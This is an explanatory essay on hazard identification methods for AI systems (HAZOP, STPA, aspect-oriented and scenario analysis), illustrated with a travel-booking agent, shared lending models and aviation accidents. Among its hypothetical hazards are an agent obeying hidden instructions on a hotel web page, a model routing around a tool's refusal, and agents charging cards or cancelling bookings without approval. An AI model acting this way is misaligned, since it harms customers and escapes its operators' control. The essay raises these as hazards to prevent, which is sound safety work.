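*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn an analysis like this into rules that software can enforce. In its example, an agent resolves calendar clashes. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent emails colleagues to move a meeting and reveals the reason.

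The researchers listed the people affected and what each of them values, then turned each value into a possible loss. For privacy, the loss was a leak of private information, from which they derived a rule that no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. They then built a mathematical model of the agent and had a program search every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. For an agent with those three tools, this is good evidence about the hazards the researchers had specified, but the program could not look for any others.

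### How well STPA fits AI systems

Outside fields such as self-driving cars, most research on hazard analysis for machine learning has only discussed its potential, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, carried out full analyses of three systems:

- an algorithm that warns hospital staff of sepsis in premature babies
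- an algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes
- text-to-image models that artists use to make storyboards.

Information about the sepsis system came mainly from a published paper and a meeting with its developers. Information about the insulin system came from monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and information about the image models came from eight interviews and a 15-person workshop. The lead author then worked through the STPA steps and produced nine control diagrams.

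The steps carried over with some changes, which the researchers collected in a guideline called PHASE. It covers harms such as loss of privacy and creativity as well as death and injury. It also allows a component to change roles, as when the sepsis warning goes from advice that doctors may ignore to a controller because the hospital requires them to act on it. PHASE also adds scenarios in which retraining or wider use outpaces a system's safeguards, so the travel company would have to revisit its analysis whenever the developer updated the model.

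In the sepsis case, this kind of analysis can identify a hazard that an audit of the algorithm alone might miss. Such an audit might find the algorithm's accuracy acceptable, but a doctor who misunderstood the alert could still make the wrong diagnosis. The study does not establish how many hazards STPA finds, however. The lead author performed the analyses and also wrote the guideline, with checks against the literature and by experts. The researchers say their types of loss scenario are not exhaustive.

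Earlier work by Rismani and colleagues gives some reason to prefer STPA to FMEA. The machine-learning practitioners they asked about the two methods particularly liked that STPA starts from harms and maps complicated systems. When the researchers compared the methods on text-to-image models, they found STPA more structured and better at identifying hazards that arise from how a company organises its work. They expect a lack of time, money and incentives to limit the use of STPA.

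### Going through the system's aspects

Wisakanto and colleagues begin with four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains. Domain knowledge means what the system knows about a subject, such as fare rules or computer security. Impact domains cover who or what is harmed, whether individuals, society or the natural world. The categories are the top level of a five-level taxonomy, which an assessor might fill in for the travel agent like this.

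| Level | What it contains | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| TL0: aspect category | One of the four categories | Affordances |
| TL1: aspect group | A major division of the category | Access to outside systems |
| TL2: aspect | A specific characteristic | Permission to charge a saved card |
| TL3: hazard cluster | A group of related hazards | Payments the customer did not approve |
| TL4: hazard | An individual hazard | A hotel's web page contains hidden instructions, and the agent buys an upgrade |

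The researchers want the top three levels to cover any AI system in outline. They leave the lower two incomplete so that assessors can add entries, drawing on risk catalogues, incident records, experts and suggestions from language models.

Three kinds of analysis help them do this. In bottleneck analysis, the assessor raises one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system and holds the others fixed. With much better planning, for example, the travel agent might buy refundable tickets on six flights, wait for prices to fall and cancel five. The customer's card could reach its limit in the meantime, or the airline could close the account.

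Competence-incompetence analysis separates harm caused by an agent's success from harm caused by its failure. An incompetent flight-booking agent might confuse San José in Costa Rica with San Jose in California. A competent one, told to find the cheapest fare, might book a longer journey that stops at the customer's destination and tell the customer to get off early. Many airlines forbid this and may cancel the return flight. Competence and incompetence can also combine, as when the agent finds this trick but forgets that the customer's suitcase will continue to the final stop.

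Aspect interaction analysis examines aspects in pairs. For example, an agent that knows about visas and can cancel bookings might wrongly decide that the customer needs a visa, then cancel the trip. A system with 30 aspects has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend examining larger groups only where someone already knows of a threat or has thought of one.

They say they prefer breadth to depth, and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This makes sense for an initial search, because a hazard must be listed, even if poorly described, before anyone can study it further. But broad entries are of limited use to engineers. For example, "Payments the customer did not approve" lacks the information the control structure gave about where to put a check.

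### Which hazards each method finds

A good analyst could reach most hazards with any of the methods, but each makes some hazards much easier to find than others.

| Hazard | HAZOP | STPA | Aspect-oriented analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books the wrong airport | "Other than" | An unsafe "book" action | Incompetence with place names |
| The agent changes the payment method without asking | "Other than" | An unsafe "charge" action, with feedback missing | Permission to charge a card |
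| The agent books a cheap fare that breaks the airline's rules | Missed if the intent is only "cheapest fare" | Found if the airline is in the control structure | Competence with fares |
| After a storm, thousands of agents take every remaining seat within seconds | Missed, because each booking matches its intent | Missed if the boundary contains one agent | Impact on transport |

HAZOP and STPA work best on the first two hazards, which occur within a single booking. The aspect-oriented method is more useful for the last two because it has analysts consider what the agent does well and people other than the customer. If the company could use only one method, its choice might depend on whether it worried more about individual bookings or wider effects.

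### Replacing the agent with the bare model

Now remove the travel company, so that the model's developer has to look for hazards without knowing about any flights, cards or budgets.

HAZOP applies guidewords to a design intent, and a general-purpose model has no specific one. The developer could write "return a helpful answer to the request", but applying the guidewords to that reveals little. "No answer" may be a nuisance, a danger or the right response, depending on the request, and for "more" the intent sets no price or other limit that could be exceeded. McDermid and colleagues observe that the idea of deviation works up to a point for conventional systems, because a tight scope lets analysts say what the system is deviating from. They think its use for general-purpose AI needs further research.

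One of their suggestions is to use tests and red teaming to identify general classes of deviation, which application builders would then interpret in context. A developer might report, for example, that its model tends to try another route when a tool refuses a request. This tendency is not yet a hazard, but it would prompt the travel company to ask what happens when a card is declined.

New guidewords still require a context. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes an exercise in which decision-makers have 90 minutes to find unrecorded objections using a different set of guidewords, including "partial", "deferred" and "assumed". However, they apply these guidewords to a system in a described setting.

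When STPA is applied to a bare model, the control structure lacks the part that matters most to the traveller, because the model cannot book, cancel or charge anything until a customer connects it to tools. The developer can still list losses and map who in its own organisation chooses the training data, sets the filters and can withdraw a faulty version. That could reveal hazards such as complaints about payments never reaching the people who train the model, but it would not reveal that the travel company had forgotten to ask for approval.

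Two teams responded to this problem by, in effect, going back to use-case scoping. Rismani and colleagues studied the image models, which people can use for almost anything, and found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. They therefore analysed the creation and publication of one specific output, such as a storyboard. Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with a specific task, because the wide scope of general-purpose agents makes precise safety requirements hard to write.

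The aspect-oriented method loses the least when the operating context is undefined. Capabilities and domain knowledge belong to the model, so the developer can assess them before it has any customers. The developer can describe affordances and impact domains only conditionally, as in "if someone lets the model make payments, it may overspend." These warnings are useful, but there is one for every tool that a customer might connect, and the developer has little basis for ranking them. Bottleneck analysis also becomes harder to limit, since the highest plausible level of access is whatever the most reckless customer might grant. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to define the scope of use at the start, so their method depends on context too.

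| Method | What it needs | What remains for the bare model |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | A design intent for each part | General tendencies that customers can interpret |
| STPA | Losses and a control structure | Losses, and the developer's own organisation |
| Aspect-oriented analysis | The system's abilities, knowledge and affordances, and where harm could occur | Abilities and knowledge in full, the rest as "if" statements |

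### Using language models to do the analysis

If hazard analysis works best on one application at a time, someone has to do it for thousands of applications. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, give an idea of the work involved. A small system with 20 control actions can have four types of unsafe action for each, and four types of loss scenario for each of those:

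20 × 4 = 80 unsafe control actions

80 × 4 = 320 loss scenarios

Language models could make this practical if their analyses were good enough. In an early test, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to analyse an emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand, and compared the results with published analyses by experts. ChatGPT was too unreliable to use alone, but experts could get better results through repeated exchanges with it than by themselves. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the answers more relevant but less comprehensive.

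Later tests of models working alone also found problems. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in both ChatGPT's and Gemini's analyses, although ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) recommends work on prompts, specialised training and reasoning to make HAZOP results more reliable.

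Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported much higher scores. They gave GPT-4o a control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the actions and 49 of the scenarios to be correct and useful.

The score for scenarios is less impressive than it looks. The list of hazards included some from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. The diagram showed aircraft brakes, but one scenario described a communication error that stopped a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers still marked all 22 as correct and useful. The researchers also acknowledge that the model may have seen their examples in training, because the examples came from the published *STPA Handbook*. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which is now well out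 of date, but a more generous reviewer would also raise the score.

The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, which is meant to stop it from skipping any. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

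However, the model writes the control structure freely in an earlier step. If it leaves out "cancels a booking", the tool never creates those four slots, and the finished worksheet doesn't show that anything is missing. Tetteh and colleagues also warn that without safeguards such tools may cite standards that do not exist or write constraints too vague to test.

### Whether these studies measure completeness

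None of these studies compares an analysis with an independent record of the hazards that a system turned out to have. Most of them measure whether the entries are correct, which doesn't show what share of the hazards the analysis found. Suppose a model lists 50 unsafe control actions and 39 are correct. Its score is 39 out of 50 whether the system has 60 unsafe control actions in total, of which the model found 65%, or 400, of which it found less than 10%.

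Two studies come closer to measuring completeness. Qi and colleagues considered how comprehensive the answers were, but they used human analyses as the baseline, and those may have had gaps too. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also asked their model which hazards could lead to which losses, using 75 pairs from the handbook. The model found every link recorded in the handbook and some that were missing from it, such as the link between the unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation and the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". This measures completeness, but only for links between hazards and losses that were already listed.

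Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design. Their stronger pair of models recovered 26 of 29 safety principles, and a weaker pair recovered 15. The researchers had derived those principles using STPA as well, so a hazard that STPA tends to miss could be absent from both the models' output and the list used to score it.

Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, tested their tool against records of real events. The tool generates scenarios in the style of NASA's collection of voluntary safety reports, and they compared each scenario with the most similar held-out report. This shows how realistic the scenarios are. To measure completeness, they would have had to count how many of the reports had a matching scenario, and even that would cover only the kinds of event that people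 report. Engineers have measured the completeness of HAZOP in industry, but these studies offer no equivalent figure for AI systems.

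## Scenario methods

HAZOP and STPA produce little for a bare model because the analyst has no purpose, users or tools to describe. In scenario methods, the analyst invents these. A scenario describes a chain of events from a cause to a harm, so the analyst must decide who is using the model, what for, and what it connects to. These decisions give the model an operating context for that scenario only.

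A developer can give a general-purpose model an operating context by imagining one, for example that most lenders in one country use the model to decide who gets a loan. This scenario gives the model a purpose, a setting and some of its interfaces, such as bank statements and credit files. The developer can assume the rest, including whether a loan officer checks the result. Use-case scoping produces a similar description, but with a real customer who can correct it. Because a scenario has no such customer, any hazard the developer finds depends on the assumptions being roughly right. However, scenarios let the developer examine uses that do not exist yet.

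STPA also ends with scenarios, but they explain unsafe actions in a system that analysts have already described.

### Working forwards from a cause

In forward construction, the analyst starts from a capability, condition or event and keeps asking what could happen next. Engineers often draw the answers as an event tree, which branches wherever events could go more than one way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces six risks forwards, including cyberattacks and gradual loss of control.

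In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) describe a version that begins with the world around the model. An organisation picks a few driving forces, meaning events or trends that will shape its situation, combines them into scenarios, and discusses the risks in each. For the lenders, two driving forces might be how many models they choose from and whether loan officers review refusals.

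| | Officers review refusals | Refusals take effect automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders use many models | Officers catch some mistakes, and applicants can also try elsewhere | Applicants can still try elsewhere |
| Most lenders use one model | Officers may catch a mistake, or may trust a result that other lenders share | Applicants get the same wrong answer everywhere |

The bottom right corner looks the most dangerous, so the analyst follows it forwards:

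1. The developer releases an update that treats irregular income as a sign of financial trouble.
2. Forty lenders receive it on the same day. Their average accuracy barely changes, so nobody investigates.
3. Freelancers and seasonal workers who have always repaid their loans start to receive refusals.
4. They apply to other lenders, which use the same model. Each application also leaves a mark on their credit files, which makes the next refusal more likely.
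5. Some borrow at much higher interest rates, and others close their businesses.

A small calculation shows why the shared model matters. Suppose that each lender wrongly refuses 10% of the people who would repay, and that someone applies to five lenders:

five lenders whose mistakes are independent: 0.1⁵ = 1 person in 100,000 refused by all five

five lenders with one model that always gives the same answer: 0.1 = 1 person in 10 refused by all five

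Real lenders would fall between the two cases, because they add their own rules and separate models can make similar mistakes. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so a lender that studied only its own system would have no reason to notice the difference.

### Working backwards from a harm

In backward construction, analysts start from a harm and ask how it could come about. Koessler and Schuett recommend the fishbone diagram for this. Analysts write the harm at the head of a fish and draw categories of causes as bones branching off its spine. Within each category, they keep asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. In Koessler and Schuett's example, the harm at the head is a failed aircraft tyre. One cause under "machinery" is mismatched tyres, and one reason for the mismatch is that a mechanic replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

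For the lenders, the head could be "thousands of people who would repay a loan cannot get one anywhere."

| Category | Cause | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Lenders' software makes the same mistakes | Several suppliers built their products on one model |
| People | Loan officers rarely overturn a refusal | They have to justify each exception in writing |
| Environment | Many local people have irregular incomes | A large factory has closed |
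| Methods | Lenders test only average accuracy | Nobody tests what happens to people whom other lenders have refused |
| Management | Lenders do not know that they share a model | Their contracts name the supplier, not the model underneath |
| Money | Lenders switched to the same product | It was the cheapest |

In the forward story, the harm depended on a model update, but the factory closure could cause the same harm without one. The fishbone also identified lenders that do not know they share a model, but it left out the marks on applicants' credit files. Koessler and Schuett warn that the method does not handle feedback loops, in which an effect makes its own cause worse. An analyst who forgets a category will miss the causes in it, and sometimes the diagram only organizes what people already knew.

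Each direction has a further weakness. An analyst can work backwards only from a harm that somebody has already identified. Working forwards can reveal previously unidentified harms, but almost any event could lead to thousands of others, and there is no rule for when to stop.

Koessler and Schuett therefore advise companies to combine several techniques. They collected more than 100 from a leading standard on risk assessment and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, then selected ten, leaving out many that engineers had designed for hardware failures. Three of the ten are for identifying risks: scenario analysis, the fishbone diagram and classifications of known risks. They recommend scenario analysis and the fishbone diagram but "strongly" recommend classifications, partly because these can supply the categories for a fishbone diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues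 also have assessors trace risks in both directions.

### From a story to a register entry

The story about freelancers is too specific for a hazard register. To turn it into an entry, the analyst can:

1. Remove one detail at a time and ask whether a similar harm could still happen. Without the freelancers, it could happen to someone else. Without the update, a factory closure could cause it. Without the shared model, most applicants could go to another lender, so the shared model is the hazard.
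2. Write down the context that the story assumed.
3. Rate the general condition, not the story.
4. Assign controls and owners.
5. Note an early sign that events are following the scenario.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Many lenders rely on one model for credit decisions, so they make the same mistakes about the same people |
| Assumed context | Consumer lending; most lenders use this model; refusals take effect without review |
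| Potential consequences | People who would repay cannot borrow; lenders all make the same bad loans and lose money together |
| Initial risk | Severity major; likelihood unknown until someone counts the lenders |
| Controls | The developer sends updates to a few lenders first; lenders pass refused applications to a person or an unrelated model |
| Owner | The developer for updates, each lender for reviews, nobody yet for the market as a whole |
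| Early sign | Several lenders' refusal rates for one group rise in the same week |

The analyst finds the second consequence, which was not in the story, by reducing the story to its general condition, because a shared model can wrongly approve people as well as wrongly refuse them.

The developer needs the assumed context to know when to look at the entry again. The entry can wait if only two small lenders use the model, but the developer should rate the entry immediately if a supplier to 30 banks signs a contract.

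### Scenarios in law and government

Measure 2.2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires providers to develop scenarios for every systemic risk they have identified. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be "appropriate", but the Code sets no minimum. Providers develop the scenarios after searching for risks, so the scenarios help them understand risks they have already listed. A provider that had not thought of shared credit decisions would not have to write a scenario about them.

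The provider's risk modelling must still build on these scenarios, and its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario. However, the Code also gives providers a reason to identify fewer scenarios. A provider can skip outside evaluation of a new model for a given risk if the model is as safe as an earlier one. One of the conditions is that the provider does not reasonably foresee a "materially different" scenario for that risk.

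Governments use scenarios on a larger scale, to prepare for different versions of the future. The UK's Government Office for Science developed its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it, and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030:

2⁵ = 32 combinations

The team removed combinations that seemed implausible or contradictory, and the experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they thought most varied and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set. It again has five scenarios, but now six uncertainties, because it separates job losses from adoption. It gives no probabilities and leaves out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against each scenario.

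The office encourages officials to ask what each scenario would mean for their own field, and a developer could do the same with lending. In the scenario "Transformation Economy", people no longer take part in most tasks and few companies control the best models, so shared mistakes would be common and few people would be there to catch them. In "Open Frontier", many companies compete and lenders have more choice, though they might all choose the same free model. These futures are useful starting points but much too broad to go into a register, so someone still has to work out specific hazards from them, such as a misread bank statement.

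### Putting numbers on scenarios

Koessler and Schuett preferred methods without numbers, because estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened is especially hard. They still think companies should try. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has done so for cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break each scenario into four factors:

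expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate each factor first without AI, then with AI of various abilities. Modest changes can add up quickly. If AI raised every factor by half (an invented figure), the damage would rise fivefold:

1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1

Errors multiply in the same way, so experts who overestimated each factor by half would also overestimate the damage fivefold.

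The team's categories of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 combinations. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, reduced similar categories to nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured attacks that had been common and removed those that seemed unrealistic or similar to others.

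Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part, and they assessed one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. This scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, because it had ten factors and the experts considered five levels of AI ability for each. They gave a range and an explanation with every estimate, and revised their answers after a group discussion.

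To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five fictional experts. Its estimates suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven scenarios and reduced it in two: espionage, and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers give two reasons for the reductions. The first is that the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The second, a quirk of the method, is that they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which lowered the averages.

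Both groups assessed a ransomware scenario, and the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which seems right.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* guessed that researchers would do better to ask experts directly about the outcome than to build such models. The reply acknowledged that some experts had found the AI test tasks irrelevant to the attack steps they were estimating. Murray and colleagues also accept that breaking an attack into narrow steps can leave out possibilities that an expert's overall judgement would include. Their main defence is that experts who disagree about an overall estimate can use the steps to find where they disagree. This is useful, but it helps more with analysing a known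 hazard than with finding a new one.

Other researchers have asked for estimates under different assumptions about the future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks under two scenarios, business as usual and a future with practical measures to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030.

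In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. An estimate with such a specific condition is useful to a developer because the developer can run the test to check whether the condition holds.

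### Asking people and models for harms

Scenario writing also depends on people thinking of possible harms, and researchers have tested ways to generate more of them. For each of five planned uses of AI, *AHA!* (Buçinca et al., 2023) combined common ways for AI to go wrong with the different people the use could affect. It turned each combination into a short, unfinished story, which crowd workers and a language model completed by describing a harm.

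This produced 4,113 harms, or more than 800 for each use. Crowd workers and the model together gave more varied answers than either did alone, which is a good reason to use both. But variety doesn't show that the harms are new, since they could all belong to subdomains that the AI Risk Repository already contains.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) compared models fine-tuned on harms reported in the news with general instruction-following models. A small fine-tuned model produced descriptions of harms similar in quality to GPT-4's. The general models also missed some categories of harm that the fine-tuned models covered. A developer that used only a general chatbot might therefore get a well-written list that omits whole categories. News reports also have gaps, since journalists can describe only harms that someone has noticed or predicted.

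*Farsight* (2024) presents a tool for people prototyping AI applications. It shows them news about related incidents, along with possible uses, affected people and harms suggested by a language model. In a study with 42 prototypers, participants became better at identifying harms by themselves after using the tool. However, the specialists who rated the harms often disagreed, so it is hard to say how much participants improved. The researchers also worry that the tool could make people focus on the harms it suggests and overlook others.

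The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and newer ones probably write more plausible harms.

### Why a convincing story can mislead

A scenario follows one path, and each added detail makes that path less likely. Suppose each of the five steps in the lending story has an 80% chance of happening, given the steps before it:

chance of all five steps = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

chance after adding a sixth = 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

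Adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more likely, but it may make it seem more likely to a reader, because the details explain how one event leads to the next. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a 1982 test on professional forecasters and analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, and the first group's was 0.14%.

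A vivid story can therefore push a hazard too far up the register. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake, by dismissing a hazard because one story about it is far-fetched. If 20 independent paths lead to the same harm and each has only a 3% chance, the harm is still fairly likely:

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

A risk total that includes only the described paths will be too low. Risk analysts often add an allowance for undescribed paths, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero to keep their models simple. They also acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favoured familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. They considered this reasonable for a 12-month forecast, because new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the total risk. This is a more serious problem for hazard identification, because unfamiliar attacks are the most likely to be missing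 from the register.

Adding experts does not necessarily help, because a panel may share the same wrong assumption. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) both expected that AI would not reach certain dangerous abilities until 2030. AI reached some of them within months of the survey. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will lead to wider adoption. But lenders might all adopt a mediocre model because it is cheap, and they would then share more frequent mistakes than if they had all adopted a better one.

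Reviewers do catch some errors. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This tested whether an expert notices a wrong number, which is easier than noticing a missing path. In experiments with diagrams of causes, people have tended to overlook missing branches.

### Why the stories need not come true

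Koessler and Schuett found little evidence that the scenarios organisations write come true. Scenarios can still be useful for hazard identification, which does not depend on accurate forecasts. A scenario only has to lead the analyst to a condition that could also cause harm in other ways. Even if the developer in the lending example never released the faulty update and the factory stayed open, "many organisations make the same mistakes about the same people" would still be worth recording in the register. The developer could then look for the same condition among landlords choosing tenants or employers sorting applications.

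Using scenarios to identify hazards works only if they differ in ways that could reveal different hazards. Ten scenarios that differ only in which bank they describe would probably lead to the same hazard. The analyst would learn more by changing who uses the model, who gets hurt, or whether the harm comes from the model's success or its failure. It also helps to include a few scenarios that the panel considers unlikely, since a panel that votes for the most plausible ones may discard the only one that reveals a new hazard.

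## Failures that hazard lists missed

Past failures show how a hazard gets through a search that was supposed to find it. There are broadly three ways, and the software that prints pharmacy labels could fail in any of them:

- Absent from the list: nobody recorded that a scanner can lose a decimal point.
- Listed but assessed in the wrong context: the register assumes that a pharmacist compares every label with the prescription, but the shop has no pharmacist at night.
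- Listed with a control that failed: the pharmacist compares them and misses the error.

A longer hazard list would help only with the missing decimal point. Addressing the night shift problem would require a better description of the operating context, and catching the overlooked error would require a better check.

### What reviews find in a chemical plant

Criticising AI developers for missing some hazards would be unfair if engineers with a complete diagram of a chemical plant also miss some. Researchers have tested how many hazards such engineers miss by comparing their analyses with an answer key.

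The dissertation *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* checked HAZOP and another method against hazards that other methods had found and against a record of real accidents. Separate analysts also studied the same object independently to see whether their results would match. Suokas and Pyy's *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* used 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from an accident database to evaluate HAZOP and three other methods. Taylor studied a risk analysis during a chemical plant's construction and then its operation, when problems can come to light without anyone being hurt.

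The share of hazards found depends heavily on whether one counts incidents or the conditions that contributed to them. Suppose an operator misreads a gauge during start-up and opens the wrong valve, and the plant has never trained anyone for this. A HAZOP team that had listed "flow to the wrong tank" would score 100% if one counts incidents, but only 33% if one counts conditions, because it identified one of three. Knowing about the wrong flow would not have shown the plant that it needed to improve its training.

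The most favourable assessment comes from the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that sells these reviews. It says a HAZOP will find nearly all the major accident scenarios in advance if it has a competent leader, an expert team, up-to-date diagrams and separate reviews of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. When its own reviews missed something, the consultancy says, the client had usually not agreed to one of those separate reviews. This explanation is plausible, because a review of normal running would not cover the operator in the start-up example. But the claim has so many conditions that it is easy to explain away any miss by saying one of them was not met.

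In one tally of about 1,000 process-industry incidents, 38% involved an unsatisfactory or missing HAZOP. The figure is a poor measure of how well a proper HAZOP works, because it combines bad reviews with reviews that never took place and leaves out the accidents that good reviews prevented.

HAZOP gives a team several chances to notice the same problem. A blocked cooling pipe may come up under "no flow" in the pipe and again under "more temperature" in the reactor. Repeating the whole review may also help. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025), which covers Indonesian oil and gas facilities, found that teams identified safeguards more completely when they revisited their studies. However, safeguards are easier to check than hazards, because an inspector can walk round the plant and count them.

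It is therefore unfair to expect AI developers to list every hazard. It is more reasonable to judge them on whether a competent team could have found a given hazard with what was known at the time and, if someone did find it, on what the organisation did about it.

### The 737 MAX: right hazard, wrong test

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Five months later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading of the angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have.

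Boeing listed "uncommanded" operation of MCAS up to the limit of its authority as a hazard in its safety analysis, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing rated the hazard "major", meaning that it was unlikely and might reduce the pilots' control of the aircraft or add to their workload. The two more serious ratings were "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

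The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would easily recognise the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately relieve the forces on the controls, and would follow memorised procedures. Boeing used these assumptions for all its aircraft models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test left out much of what the accident crews faced.

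| | Boeing's simulator test | The accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Testers made the tail surface move as MCAS would move it | A sensor read about 20° too high on Lion Air and 59° higher than its twin on Ethiopian Airlines |
| Signs of trouble | A turning trim wheel, heavier controls and a dropping nose | Heavier controls and repeated nose-down movements, plus a shaking control column and warnings that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed |
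| Pilots' response | Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it | Neither crew began that procedure at the first nose-down movement |

MCAS could also act again five seconds after a pilot corrected it. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the electric controls for the tail surface, but they took some time to reach that procedure.

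Boeing wanted to know how pilots would respond to MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the 737 MAX, "regardless of underlying cause", so it did not simulate a faulty sensor. This approach can efficiently cover causes that nobody has listed, but only if the cause doesn't also impair the people responding. Similarly, a pharmacist's check of each label works only if whatever caused the error doesn't also interfere with the pharmacist. In the MAX, the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off extra warnings, so the same fault created the hazard and distracted the pilots who were supposed to control it.

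The 737 MAX is a case of a hazard assessed in the wrong context. Running the test with a faulty sensor might have helped, but a longer list of hazards would have made little difference. Boeing had an opportunity to run that test in 2016, when it extended MCAS to lower speeds and had pilots reassess the hazards in the simulator. The hazard rating stayed the same after that reassessment.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said that the crews reacted differently than Boeing and the FAA had expected. The NTSB was working from preliminary information and did not treat the pilots' responses as the only factor in the crashes.

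### Reagan airport: the data were already there

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The helicopter was on Route 4, which passed close to the path that aircraft follow to land on Runway 33. Helicopters had to stay below 200 feet to keep clear of landing aircraft, and controllers also relied on visual separation, in which pilots look out for other aircraft and avoid them.

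The NTSB later went through records from October 2021 to December 2024. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the airport had 944,179 commercial flight operations in that time, and 15,214 occasions on which an airliner and a helicopter came close to each other. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The period lasted 1,188 days:

15,214 ÷ 1,188 ≈ 13 close encounters a day

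1,188 ÷ 85 ≈ 14 days between the closest ones

The NTSB published its final report in February 2026. Its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to an approach path. It also cites the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data, and to act on recommendations for reducing the risk of a collision near the airport. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) adds air traffic control's over-reliance on visual separation. The report makes 33 recommendations, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

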